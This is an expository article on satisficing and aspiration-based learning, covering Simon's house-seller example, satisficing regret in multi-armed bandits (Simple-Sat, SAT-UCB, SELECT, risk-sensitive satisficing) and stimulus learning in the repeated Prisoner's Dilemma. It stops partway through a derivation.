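# Satisficing bandits and aspiration-based learning in repeated games

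## Satisficing, bandits and repeated games: the basic ideas

Satisficing is accepting the first option that meets a set standard, instead of looking for the best one. The standard is the decision-maker's aspiration level, A, and a payoff is satisfactory if it is at least A. Aspiration-based learning applies this rule to repeated choices. The learner, who may be a person, a firm or a computer program, repeats a choice that meets the standard and tries something else when results fall short. Researchers have studied such learners in two main settings. In the multi-armed bandit, a single learner tries out different options, and its choices do not change the rewards each option offers. In a repeated game, two or more learners interact over many rounds, and each one's choices affect the others' payoffs.

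### Simon's house seller

The idea of satisficing goes back to the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon. Economists of the 1950s usually assumed a decision-maker who knew the relevant facts, had a stable ranking of outcomes and could calculate which action led to the best one. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon saw no evidence that people carry out such calculations when a choice is at all complex. He wanted a theory of rational choice that fits the information and computing power people have.

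One of Simon's examples is a person selling a house. The seller decides that $15,000 (in 1955 money) is an acceptable price, counts any offer of at least that much as satisfactory, and takes the first satisfactory offer. Under this rule $16,000 and $25,000 are both satisfactory, though any sensible seller would rather have $25,000. Simon had answers to this objection. Offers may arrive one at a time, so that the seller has to accept or reject $16,000 without knowing whether an offer of $25,000 will ever come. And if extra money matters much less beyond some point, sorting offers into satisfactory and unsatisfactory may approximate the seller's preferences closely enough.

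A threshold rule can even be optimal. In an appendix, Simon worked out the best acceptance price for a seller who knows the odds of every future offer. On any day, it equals the price the seller can expect from refusing that day's offer and choosing optimally afterwards. Suppose a house must be sold within three days, and each day brings one offer, equally likely to be $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000. On the last day the seller accepts any offer, which will be $15,000 on average. On the second day the seller should therefore accept only $15,000 or more, and can expect $16,000 by doing so. The best acceptance price for the first day is therefore $16,000.

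This seller behaves exactly like a satisficer. Calculating the acceptance price is hard because it requires virtually complete information about future offers. Simon suggested that a seller without this information will start with a high price, watch what people offer, and adjust the price until an offer is good enough.

Simon generalized this into a principle he called vague: the aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. Lowering the aspiration means that some option will eventually be satisfactory, and raising it narrows the choice when too many are. A disappointed searcher can also keep the same aspiration and look for options not considered before. Simon called searchers who tend to do this more persistent. Most bandit and game models leave little room for such a search because they give the learner a short, fixed list of actions,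 so the learner can respond to disappointment only by changing its action or its aspiration.

The term "aspiration level" is older than Simon's paper. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in their survey *Satisficing*, trace it to the psychologists Tamara Dembo, who used the German word in 1931, and Kurt Lewin, who used the English one in 1935. Simon introduced the word "satisficing", a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice", in a second paper in 1956, which illustrated the idea with a model of an animal looking for food.

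### One learner and a passive environment

Whether satisficing is sensible depends on what the decision-maker can know. Artinger and colleagues conclude that it typically does worse than optimizing when people know all the options, all the possible outcomes and their probabilities. It can do better than much more complex strategies when nobody can list the possible outcomes in advance. The multi-armed bandit falls somewhere between those cases because the learner knows the options but has to find out how good each one is.

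A slot machine with a single lever is called a "one-armed bandit", so a choice among several levers is called a multi-armed bandit. *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard, 2015) sets out the standard version before adapting it to satisficers. In each round, the learner picks one arm and receives a random reward. Each arm's rewards follow a fixed probability distribution with its own mean. The learner sees only the rewards of the arms it pulls. It has to try arms to learn about them, but pulling a poor arm yields less on average than pulling a better one. This tension is called the explore-exploit tradeoff.

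Suppose a learner with a threshold of $4 chooses among three arms that pay $2, $5 and $6 on average. A threshold, written τ, is a fixed aspiration level that comes from outside the learner. If the learner settles on the $5 arm, it gives up an average of $1 a round compared with the best arm. Its standard regret is the running total of that loss, which comes to $100 over a hundred rounds. Its satisficing regret is zero, because satisficing regret counts only how far an arm's average payoff falls below the threshold.

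The learner sees neither figure because it does not know the means. One pull of the $5 arm may well pay $3. A learner that judges arms by single payoffs would then abandon an arm that is good enough on average, while a learner that estimates each arm's mean might stay with it. Reverdy and colleagues define separate objectives for the mean reward and the immediate reward. The first kind ignores how much an arm's rewards vary around their mean, and they add the second to make the learner's choices more robust.

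The environment is passive because the arms do not respond to the learner's choices. The $6 arm pays $6 on average however often the learner pulls it, so early mistakes cost money but do not change each arm's average payoff.

### Two learners who change each other's payoffs

In a repeated game this is no longer true. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players either cooperates or defects. For two sellers, cooperating might mean keeping prices high and defecting undercutting the other. *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts, 2008) uses the payoffs below in its simulations. The row player's payoff comes first in each pair.

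| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Row defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs have conventional names. When one player defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets T, the temptation (4), and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff (0). Each player gets R, the reward (3), if both cooperate, and P, the punishment (1), if both defect. Any game with T > R > P > S is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

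Row earns more by defecting whatever Column does, getting 4 instead of 3 if Column cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if Column defects. The same holds for Column. Mutual defection is therefore the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player can earn more by changing only their own strategy. The mathematician John Nash introduced the concept in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950) and proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one such equilibrium, provided players may choose at random among their actions.

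But both players would prefer 3 each to 1 each. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no other outcome is better for at least one player and worse for none, so mutual defection is not Pareto efficient. Stark (2010) calls an equilibrium of this kind a "social dilemma". The idea may be older than the game. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the decision theorist Howard Raiffa thought that economists had probably known long before 1950 that an equilibrium could fail to be Pareto efficient.

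Satisficing players do not know the payoff table, so they cannot reason from it. Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray (1994), in *Aspirations, Adaptive Learning and Cooperation in Repeated Games*, contrast two families of learning models. In "belief learning", a player knows its own payoffs, watches the other player's moves, predicts the next one and calculates the best response. In "stimulus learning", a player knows neither the payoff table nor what the other player has done. It remembers its own moves and payoffs, and compares the payoffs with its aspiration. It also knows nothing of the other player's motives, and may not realize that there is another player. The models that Izquierdo and colleagues study are stimulus-learning models, descended from a 1955 theory by the psychologists Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller.

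To a learner of this kind, the Prisoner's Dilemma looks like a bandit with two arms. One arm pays 3 or 0 and the other pays 4 or 1. If Column cooperated with a fixed probability q, the game really would be a bandit. Cooperating would earn Row 3q on average, and defecting would earn 4q + (1 − q), which is 3q + 1. Defecting would earn exactly 1 more on average whatever the value of q, and a patient experimenter would eventually discover that.

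But q changes in response to Row's actions. When Row defects on a cooperating Column, Column's payoff drops from 3 to 0. If Column's aspiration is 2, Column is disappointed and becomes more likely to defect as well. Row's gain from 3 to 4 may then turn into a fall from 3 to 1, and Row can't tell why from its own experience. Bendor and colleagues call this a feedback effect and make it the center of their theory.

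A player's change of habit provokes a response from the other player because the two meet repeatedly. If each player instead drew a new partner every round from a large population, one player's change would hardly affect anyone's average payoff, so others would not respond to it. In this respect, playing against a large population is closer to a bandit problem than to a repeated game between two players.

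### Three meanings of "optimal"

It is easy to ask whether a satisficer ends up playing optimally and to get three different answers, because the word has three meanings.

Optimal play in a passive environment means pulling the best arm, the one with the highest mean reward. In the example above, that is the $6 arm.

Against another player, it can mean the best reply, the action that earns the most given what the other is doing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this is always to defect. In a repeated game, however, the best long-run plan may differ from the best action in a single round. Against somebody who answers every defection with a long spell of defecting, a far-sighted player may do best to cooperate. Satisficers do not plan in this way, and Bendor and colleagues compare their behavior with the Nash equilibrium of the one-round game. Most work on aspirations uses "best reply" in this one-round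 sense.

Optimal play can also mean reaching the outcome with the highest joint payoff, which is the sum of all players' payoffs. In the table above, the joint payoff is 6 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection, and 4 for each of the two lopsided outcomes. Players who took turns exploiting each other would average 2 apiece, which is worse than the 3 each gets from mutual cooperation. Maximizing the joint payoff is a stronger requirement than Pareto efficiency. The outcome in which Row gets 4 and Column gets 0 is Pareto efficient, because any change would hurt Row, but its joint payoff is 4 rather than 6.

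A bandit problem has no second player, so only the best arm matters. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the other two meanings of "optimal", best reply and highest joint payoff, conflict. If both players choose their best reply, they earn 1 each. To reach the highest joint payoff, both must pass up the extra point they could earn by defecting in each round. A result that "satisficers learn to cooperate" is therefore a success if the standard is joint payoff, but a failure if it is best reply. Which standard matters depends on whose interests count. When two firms learn to keep prices high, for example, their cooperation hurts their customers.

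### Where the aspiration comes from

A satisficer's behavior depends heavily on its aspiration, the number it compares its payoffs with. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a player with an aspiration of 0.5 is content with mutual defection. With an aspiration of 2, it is content with mutual cooperation but not with mutual defection. With an aspiration of 3.5, it is content only when it defects and the other player cooperates, so two such players can never be satisfied at the same time.

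The simplest way to set the threshold is from outside the learning process. An engineer, for example, may need a part that meets a given specification and not care how far the part exceeds it. Reverdy and colleagues treat the threshold this way, as something the decision-maker has to supply. In their 1994 paper, Bendor and colleagues also hold aspirations constant during play, but they require each player's aspiration to equal the average payoff that player ends up with. They reason that people whose standards stayed out of line with their results would sooner or later revise those standards.

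An aspiration can also follow the learner's own payoffs as they come in. In a common version, A moves a fixed fraction of the way toward each new payoff. If A is 2, the payoff is 4 and the fraction is one tenth, the new aspiration is 2.2. In a model by Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998), for example, players periodically update their aspirations from the payoffs they have experienced. Such aspirations can fall as well as rise, so two players who have long defected on each other may come to regard a payoff of 1 as normal.

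Finally, an aspiration can follow what other people earn. A firm may judge its profit by the industry average, and a newcomer may adopt the standards of those who came before. *Reinforcement Behavior in Repeated Games* (Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray, 1998) describes aspirations as "socially inherited", which is close to the second case. Unlike a player who looks only at its own past, a player who compares itself with others has a reason to stay dissatisfied if it earns 1 while they earn 3, however long it has been earning 1. But if the standard is the average, somebody will always be below it unless everyone earns the same.

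The main question about learners with adaptive aspirations is whether their aspirations settle at a good-enough level or lead them to an optimum, and, if they reach an optimum, which one and under what conditions. An aspiration that rises with success might push a learner off one merely decent option after another until only the best is left. It might also settle at whatever the learner already gets, leaving no reason to keep searching. With two learners, each one's aspiration depends on payoffs that the other is changing, and "the optimum" could mean either the best reply or the highest joint payoff.

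## Fixed thresholds in bandits: why regret can stop growing

Standard regret and satisficing regret are both simple sums. If μ* is the best arm's mean reward and μₜ is the mean of the arm the learner pulls in round t, then after T rounds

standard regret = Σ (μ* − μₜ)

satisficing regret = Σ max(τ − μₜ, 0)

with both sums running from round 1 to round T. (In bandit problems T is the number of rounds, not the temptation payoff.) The second formula follows Michel, Hajiabolhassan and Ortner (2023), in *Regret Bounds for Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*. An arm above the threshold contributes zero, not a negative amount, so a surplus in one round never makes up for a shortfall in another.

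Take three arms with means of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, and a threshold of 0.6.

| Arm's mean reward | Standard regret per pull | Satisficing regret per pull |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

A learner that pulls these arms 50, 40 and 10 times has a standard regret of 12 and a satisficing regret of 1. The threshold is realizable, since at least one arm reaches it. The satisficing gap, from the threshold down to the best arm below it, is 0.1. The exceeding gap, from the threshold up to the best arm, is 0.3. In the calculations below, rewards vary randomly around their means with a standard deviation of 1, so a single pull gives very little information about an arm's mean.

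### Why a maximizer has to keep checking

A maximizer here aims at the first of the three optima, the best arm. Its standard regret must keep growing without limit, though slowly. Lai and Robbins (1985) proved in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules* that a learner that does well whatever the arms' means are must pull every inferior arm a number of times that grows at least in proportion to log T. For normally distributed rewards with a standard deviation of 1, an arm whose mean is Δ below the best needs about (2/Δ²) log T pulls in the long run. In the example, that is 50 log T pulls of the 0.7 arm and 12.5 log T pulls of the 0.5 arm, for a standard regret of about 15 log T. This minimum doubles between a thousand rounds and a million, because the natural logarithm rises from 6.9 to 13.8.

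To see where the logarithm comes from, suppose the 0.9 arm's average drops below 0.7 by chance. A maximizer that permanently dropped the arm would lose 0.2 a round from then on. More pulls make this mistake less likely, but no finite number rules it out. After n pulls, the chance that an arm's average is too low by at least Δ is at most exp(−nΔ²/2). The total loss from a mistake grows with the length of the game, so the learner has to reduce this chance to about 1/T, which takes about (2/Δ²) log T pulls. This rough argument gives the same expression as Lai and Robbins's bound.

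A satisficer holding the 0.7 arm only needs to know whether that arm's mean is at least 0.6, not whether another arm is better. Every pull of the arm adds evidence about this and, because the arm is satisfactory, adds no satisficing regret. The arm can still look bad by chance. After n pulls, the probability that its average is below 0.6 is at most exp(−n/200), and these probabilities shrink so fast that their sum over an endless run of pulls is less than 200. A similar sum limits how often the 0.5 arm can look satisfactory. The expected number of mistakes therefore stays bounded however long the learner plays.

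The satisficer can stop checking because it knows in advance that at least one arm reaches 0.6. A maximizer with comparable knowledge can also stop. Bubeck, Perchet and Rigollet (2013), in *Bounded regret in stochastic multi-armed bandits*, studied a learner that knows the best arm's mean and how far the second-best arm lies below it. This learner can set a threshold between the two means, and its standard regret stays bounded. If it knows only the gap between the arms, its regret still grows logarithmically. Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, later corrected a claim about the opposite case, showing that knowing only the best arm's mean is enough to keep regret bounded.

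### Why ordinary bandit algorithms don't solve the problem

A good maximizer can be a poor satisficer, even though the best arm is satisfactory whenever any arm is, because it may keep checking the other arms. UCB1, a standard bandit algorithm, computes an upper confidence bound for each arm by adding a margin for uncertainty to the arm's average reward so far. It then pulls the arm with the highest bound. The margin shrinks with each pull of the arm and grows slowly while the arm is idle, so UCB1 keeps returning to every arm, including those below the threshold. In the example, it pulls the 0.5 arm at least 12.5 log T times, and each pull adds 0.1 to the satisficing regret, for a total of at least 1.25 log T. Its many pulls of the 0.9 arm do not reduce this total.

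Another method is to test all the arms, choose one and play it for the remaining rounds. Suppose that after the tests there is one chance in a thousand of choosing the 0.5 arm. The expected satisficing regret from that mistake is 100 over a million rounds and 1,000 over ten million, because the learner ignores later rewards and never corrects its choice. Longer tests reduce the risk, but the learner then has to lengthen them as T grows, and the tests include pulls of the 0.5 arm. The method also works badly for maximizers. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) shows that it limits standard regret to roughly T^(2/3), which grows far faster than log T.

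A satisficer with bounded regret must therefore stay with an arm that seems good enough, but keep watching its rewards and be ready to switch.

### Satisfaction and confidence

Reverdy and colleagues defined eight versions of the satisficing problem by combining their choice between mean and immediate rewards with two others. The first is how high the threshold is. If it lies above the second-best arm's mean, only the best arm is acceptable, and they treat the problem as an ordinary bandit. The second is whether the learner must be certain that its arm meets the threshold or only, say, 95% confident.

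The best arm can depend on whether the learner judges arms by their mean or immediate rewards. Suppose one arm pays 3 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and another pays 4 with a standard deviation of 3. If the learner needs at least 2 in each round, the first arm pays enough about 84% of the time and the second only about 75%.

Reverdy and colleagues concluded that satisficing regret grows at least like log T, as in the standard problem, if the learner requires certainty, but can stay bounded if it accepts less confidence. Their algorithms adapt their earlier UCL algorithm, which, like UCB1, gives each arm an optimistic estimate and pulls the arm with the highest. In the satisficing versions, the learner may pull any arm whose estimate reaches the threshold, so it can stay with its current arm. The versions for limited confidence also keep the degree of optimism fixed instead of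 letting it rise over time.

The experiments used four arms with means of 1, 2, 3 and 4. With a threshold of 2.5, satisficing regret kept rising for the algorithm that required certainty but leveled off for the one that required 95% confidence. When the goal was instead to find the best arm, the algorithm that required 95% confidence earned almost as much as the standard one while switching arms about half as often, which matters if switching takes a lot of time or money.

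This result depends partly on how they count regret. If the learner is confident enough that an arm meets the threshold, pulling it adds no regret, even if the arm is actually below the threshold. The stricter formula at the start of this section would count that mistake in full.

The other half of their conclusion, that a learner must relax its confidence to keep satisficing regret bounded, was wrong. Reverdy and colleagues derived the logarithmic minimum from a theorem about learners that pull several arms in each round and so have to identify all the best ones. Michel and colleagues pointed out that a satisficer has to find only one satisfactory arm. It never becomes certain that the arm is good enough, but its pulls of bad arms can become so rare that their total stays finite.

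### A simple rule with bounded regret

Michel and colleagues proved this with a rule they call Simple-Sat, adapted from the work of Bubeck and colleagues. The learner first pulls every arm once. After that, if any arm's average reward is at least τ, the learner pulls the arm with the highest average. Otherwise, it picks an arm at random.

If the best arm's mean is above the threshold, each arm below it adds at most

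d + 2/d + 2d/e²

to the expected satisficing regret, where d is the arm's distance below the threshold and e is the exceeding gap. The first term pays for the initial pull. The second covers rounds in which the bad arm's average is misleadingly high. The third covers rounds in which every arm looks bad and the learner picks at random. In those rounds it picks the bad arm no more often than the best one, and the best arm can look bad only so many times before further pulls correct its average.

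In the example, only the 0.5 arm is below the threshold, so d is 0.1, e is 0.3, and the bound is 0.1 + 20 + 2.2, or about 22.3. This equals the regret from about 223 pulls of the 0.5 arm, so a constant bound isn't necessarily small, but it doesn't grow with the number of rounds.

Simple-Sat may well miss the best arm, because with a fixed threshold nothing in its rule moves the learner from a good-enough arm toward the best one. Suppose the 0.9 arm gives a reward of only 0.2 on its first pull, while the 0.7 arm's average stays above 0.6. The learner will then never try the 0.9 arm again. Its satisficing regret stops growing, but its standard regret rises by 0.2 in every round, which in the long run is much faster than a maximizer's logarithmic growth.

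Simple-Sat is meant for a threshold that some arm exceeds. For a learner that can't be sure of this, Michel and colleagues designed SAT-UCB. It works through three cases:

1. If some arm's average is at least τ, pull one of those arms.
2. If not, but some arm's upper confidence bound is at least τ, pick at random among the arms for which this is true.
3. If even the upper confidence bounds are all below τ, follow UCB1.

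The bound for a reachable threshold is the same as before except that the third term is 7d/e², which brings the total in the example to about 28. If no arm reaches the threshold, standard regret grows logarithmically, as it does under UCB1.

They also tried SAT-UCB+, which skips the random exploration in the second case and goes straight to UCB1. It did better than SAT-UCB in their experiments, but they couldn't prove that its satisficing regret stays bounded. A reviewer had found an error in an earlier draft's proof for a similar algorithm. According to *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026), the bound for SAT-UCB+ was still unproven as of November 2026.

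The main experiments used 20 arms. In the first setting, their means ran from 0 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and four arms met the threshold of 0.8. On average over 100 runs, SAT-UCB and SAT-UCB+ soon stopped accumulating satisficing regret, while UCB1 and the other algorithms kept accumulating it. The satisficing algorithm of Reverdy and colleagues did worse than the maximizing algorithm it came from. In a second setting, where more of the means were close to the threshold of 0.92, SAT-UCB's regret was higher but still leveled off.

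### Near misses

The second setting shows a weakness in these bounds. The term 2/d is 20 when an arm misses the threshold by 0.1, but 2,000 when it misses by 0.001, even though each pull of the second arm does almost no harm. The term grows because it takes on the order of 1/d² pulls to tell whether an arm is just below the threshold or just above it. Each pull of an arm below the threshold adds d to the regret, so the total is about 1/d.

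This may not matter with a handful of arms, but a seller choosing a price has a continuous range of options. If $2.00 just meets the revenue target and $1.99 falls slightly short, some prices in between miss it by arbitrarily little, so the satisficing gap is zero and the bound is infinite.

Feng, Ma and Zhu (2025), in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits*, found a way around this with an algorithm called SELECT. It doesn't try to rule out the bad arms one by one. It proposes a single candidate, tests it, and starts again if the candidate fails. To find candidates it uses an ordinary bandit algorithm, which they call the oracle. This could be UCB1 or Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible mean for each arm, given the rewards so far, and pulls the arm with the highest draw. SELECT works in stages of increasing length (Feng and colleagues call them rounds). With a finite number of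 arms, each stage goes as follows:

1. Run the oracle for 4 pulls in the first stage, 16 in the second, 64 in the third, and so on. Then choose one of these pulls at random and take its arm as the candidate. A good oracle spends most of its pulls on good arms, so the candidate is likely to be a good one, and more so in later stages.
2. Pull the candidate another 4, 16 or 64 times, and so on, whatever it pays. Feng and colleagues call this forced sampling.
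3. Compute a lower confidence bound, which is the candidate's average over its n pulls since step 2 began, minus √(4 log n / n). As long as the bound is at least τ, keep pulling the candidate and updating the bound. Once it falls below τ, start the next stage.

In the example, the margin is about 0.51 after the 64 forced pulls of the third stage. Even the 0.9 arm will usually fail then, because 0.9 − 0.51 is only 0.39. After the 256 forced pulls of the fourth stage, the margin is 0.29, and the 0.9 arm narrowly passes with a bound of about 0.61. The 0.7 arm doesn't pass until the sixth stage, after 4,096 forced pulls. SELECT's regret depends on the exceeding gap because an arm far above the threshold can pass after fewer pulls.

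Because SELECT tests the lower confidence bound, it keeps a candidate only if there is strong evidence that the arm meets the threshold. Simple-Sat keeps an arm until its average falls below the threshold, which can take a very long time if the arm is only slightly too poor. Under SELECT, a bad candidate that reaches the third step lasts only about one more pull on average, however close it is to the threshold. Good candidates also fail the test if there is little data on them, which forced sampling is meant to prevent.

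SELECT's total regret stays bounded because long searches are rare. Satisficing regret per stage roughly doubles with each new stage. But once the stages are long enough for the margin to be small compared with the exceeding gap, each has at most a one in four chance of leading to another. The expected regret from each further stage is therefore about half that of the one before, and the sum is finite.

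### How good SELECT's guarantee is

The general theorem takes any oracle whose standard regret after t pulls is at most C·t^α, leaving out logarithmic factors, with α at least 1/2 and less than 1. If some arm exceeds the threshold, SELECT's expected satisficing regret is then at most of the order of

C^(1/(1−α)) × (1/exceeding gap)^(α/(1−α))

again leaving out logarithmic factors. T does not appear. For K arms and an oracle such as UCB1, C is about √K and α is 1/2, so the expression comes to K divided by the exceeding gap. The satisficing gap doesn't appear either, so a near miss no longer makes the bound explode.

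In a later revision of the paper, Feng and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do much better. For any learner, any number of arms K of at least two, and any exceeding gap below 1/20, there is a K-armed problem in which expected satisficing regret is at least proportional to K divided by the gap, provided the game is long enough. The conference version had proved only a lower bound proportional to 1 divided by the gap.

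SELECT's constant bound is compatible with the argument by Michel and colleagues that the 2/d term is unavoidable in the worst case, because the two results cover different cases. Their argument uses a problem from Bubeck and colleagues in which the threshold equals the best arm's mean. The exceeding gap there is zero, so SELECT's constant bound is infinite. An algorithm can avoid the regret from near misses only if some arm has a mean comfortably above the threshold. A variant called SELECT-BoBW (for "best of both worlds") achieves the better of the two guarantees. It abandons a candidate during forced sampling if the candidate's upper confidence bound is below the threshold.

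SELECT's guarantee also covers continuous choices. If the mean reward is a concave function of a single number, as revenue often is of price, the bound is again of the order of 1 divided by the exceeding gap. The bound is much weaker if the learner knows only that similar arms have similar rewards. It grows like 1 over the gap to the power d + 1, where d is the number of adjustable features, and Feng and colleagues proved that this is also close to the best possible.

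### Rare but very large losses

Satisficing regret can be bounded on average and still occasionally be very large. Feng and colleagues showed that for SELECT there are two-armed problems in which satisficing regret exceeds T/14 with a probability of at least ¼ exp(−2(log T)²). This lower bound is only about 10⁻⁴² for a thousand rounds, so it doesn't show that large regret is common. But it falls too slowly as T grows for the distribution of regret to be light-tailed. In a light-tailed distribution, the chance of a regret above x falls at least as fast as exp(−x^ζ), up to constants, for some positive ζ.

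SELECT-LITE is a light-tailed version of SELECT. Its stages lengthen more gradually, so a late stage can do less damage, and its test uses wider margins. Expected satisficing regret is still bounded, though the bound is higher than SELECT's. By contrast, David Simchi-Levi and colleagues had proved that if an algorithm's standard regret is light-tailed, its expected regret must grow like a power of T rather than logarithmically.

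Feng and colleagues repeated each 10,000-round simulation 10,000 times. Very large regrets were rarer under SELECT-LITE than under SELECT, while average regret was only slightly higher. The tail of the regret distribution was thinner with ζ = 0.1 than with ζ = 0.4, although in theory it should be thicker. They attribute this to the early stages lengthening faster with the smaller value, so that the algorithm often finds a satisfactory arm in one or two stages.

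### Four arms and a year of avocados

For their basic test, Feng and colleagues used four arms with means of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and a threshold of 0.7. They varied the length of the game from 500 to 7,000 rounds and averaged the results over 5,000 repetitions. They ran the SELECT-BoBW version of SELECT and let it reuse data from earlier stages.

Satisficing regret barely grew after 2,500 rounds for SELECT, SAT-UCB and SAT-UCB+. The regret of an algorithm from Garivier and colleagues took about 6,000 rounds to level off and was the highest of all. Regret never leveled off for Thompson sampling on its own, but SELECT had the lowest regret when it used Thompson sampling as its oracle. With UCB1 as its oracle, SELECT did about as well as SAT-UCB and slightly worse than SAT-UCB+, so the simpler methods are hard to beat with so few arms.

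SELECT's advantage was clearer with continuous choices. In one problem, the learner chose a number x between 0 and 1, the mean reward was 1 − 16(x − 0.25)², and the threshold was 0.3. SELECT's satisficing regret was stable for games of more than 500 rounds, while the regret of the other three algorithms kept growing. The same happened when the learner chose two numbers.

In the most realistic test, the learner set the price of avocados, anywhere from $0 to $4. Feng and colleagues fitted a straight line to 52 weeks of organic avocado sales in New York in 2015, which gave weekly sales of 32,724 minus 7,678 for each dollar of the price, plus random variation. According to this line, the best price is about $2.13, which brings in about $34,900 a week. The threshold corresponds to about $32,800 a week, and any price between about $1.61 and $2.65 reaches it.

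SELECT's satisficing regret leveled off after about 3,000 rounds. The satisficing regret of SAT-UCB, SAT-UCB+ and LinUCB (a maximizing algorithm designed for linear relationships) did not level off in games of up to 8,000 rounds. SELECT used LinUCB as its oracle, so it could apply what it learned at one price to other prices. The two versions of SAT-UCB had to treat each price as a separate arm, which put them at a disadvantage.

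These results come from simulated buyers whose demand never changes. If a round is a week, as in the data, 3,000 rounds take nearly 58 years. Sellers' average weekly prices in 2015 ran from $1.65 to $2.34, all within the satisfactory range, so a learner that started from those prices would have had little left to find out.

Researchers have since extended bounded satisficing regret to more complicated choices. *Multi-User mmWave Beam and Rate Adaptation via Combinatorial Satisficing Bandits* (2026) does so for a learner that picks several options at once, such as radio beams and data rates for several users. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks* (2026) adapts SELECT to problems in which pulling arms uses up a limited budget. All these methods need a threshold that some arm can reach for their constant bounds, and most also assume that the arms' means stay the same. If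 the means change, *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization* (2026) recovers a constant bound for Simple-Sat only under extra assumptions, including that one particular arm stays above the threshold throughout.

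## Thresholds that are too high, too low or overtaken by change

The constant bounds for SELECT and SAT-UCB apply only to satisficing regret, and only if some arm's mean exceeds the threshold. Standard regret is measured against the best arm, and how fast it grows depends on where the threshold lies among the arms' means. The table shows what can happen when a learner uses SAT-UCB on the three arms from before, with means of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5.

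| Threshold | Arms that meet it | Satisficing regret | Standard regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | all three | zero | may grow by 0.4 a round |
| 0.6 | 0.9 and 0.7 | bounded | may grow by 0.2 a round |
| 0.8 | only 0.9 | bounded | bounded |
| 1.0 | none | grows by at least 0.1 a round | grows logarithmically |

With a threshold of 0.4, even the worst arm is good enough, so the learner may stay with it indefinitely. Satisficing regret will not include the reward the learner loses by not playing a better arm.

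Only the best arm meets a threshold of 0.8, so satisficing is the same as optimizing. Each pull of the 0.7 arm adds 0.1 to satisficing regret and 0.2 to standard regret, and each pull of the 0.5 arm adds 0.3 and 0.4, respectively. Standard regret is therefore at most twice satisficing regret, so a bound on either implies a bound on the other.

With a threshold of 1.0, no arm is good enough, and SAT-UCB falls back on UCB1.

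In the second row, no algorithm can keep satisficing regret bounded and also find the best arm eventually, as Hajiabolhassan and Ortner point out in *Online Regret Bounds for Satisficing in MDPs*. To find the best arm eventually, an algorithm would have to keep checking the 0.5 arm, as UCB1 does, and each check would add to satisficing regret.

### Adding up surpluses and shortfalls

Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, studied a rule that makes good use of a well-placed threshold. They call it risk-sensitive satisficing, or RS, and apply it to arms that pay either 1 or 0. The learner gives each arm the score

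RS = n × (E − τ)

where n is the number of times it has pulled the arm and E is the arm's average reward so far. It then pulls the arm with the highest score. Since n × E is the arm's total reward, the score is simply the arm's accumulated surplus or shortfall against the threshold.

Suppose one arm has averaged 0.4 over seven pulls and another 0.6 over two pulls. With a threshold of 0.7, both fall short. Their scores are −2.1 and −0.2, so the learner pulls the second arm. With a threshold of 0.3, both are satisfactory. Their scores are 0.7 and 0.6, so the learner pulls the first arm, which has a lower average but a longer record. The rule thus favors less-tried arms until some arm meets the threshold, and then favors familiar ones.

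Each pull changes the arm's score by the reward minus the threshold τ. If an arm is above the threshold, its score tends to rise as the learner pulls it. If it is below, its score tends to fall until another arm overtakes it, which happens sooner for worse arms. A learner that always pulls the arm with the highest average reward lacks this protection and can get stuck on a mediocre arm.

In the first of their two propositions, Tamatsukuri and Takahashi state that if at least one arm's mean exceeds the threshold, the learner will, with probability 1, eventually pull only satisfactory arms. They argue by contradiction. If the learner pulled an unsatisfactory arm forever, its score would fall without limit, and any idle arm would overtake it. So the learner must pull some satisfactory arm again and again, and that arm's score eventually becomes positive and stays positive. From then on, the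 learner won't pull an unsatisfactory arm whose score has become negative. The proposition puts no limit on how long this takes.

The second proposition concerns a threshold halfway between the means of the best and second-best arms, p₁ and p₂. It limits standard regret to the sum, over all inferior arms, of

(p₁ − pᵢ) × (1/2 + 4v/(p₁ − p₂)²)

where pᵢ is the inferior arm's mean and v is the larger of its variance and the best arm's. For two arms with means of 0.51 and 0.49, this comes to about 50. For means of 0.501 and 0.499 it is about 500, because the arms are so hard to tell apart.

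The proof of this bound is not rigorous. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi acknowledge in a footnote that it uses approximations and treats random pull counts as fixed, so the bound may be inaccurate. Regret stayed below the bound in their simulations. Simple-Sat has a proven constant bound with the same threshold, so a finite limit is not surprising in itself.

Tamatsukuri and Takahashi also ran 1,000 simulations with 100 arms whose means were drawn at random between 0 and 1. RS had lower regret than both a tuned version of UCB1 and a rule that works like Simple-Sat. The Simple-Sat-like rule did badly because it explores at random and only one of the 100 arms was good enough. The comparison with UCB1 is less informative because RS received the ideal threshold and UCB1 had no equivalent information. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi describe having such a threshold as a kind of cheating.

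### Choosing under a target that no arm reaches

RS has no counterpart to SAT-UCB's fallback. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi examine what this means for an unreachable threshold in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*. They begin by rewriting the rule. Dividing every score by the total number of pulls and then adding τ leaves the ranking of the arms unchanged, and turns the score into

(1 − ρ) × τ + ρ × E

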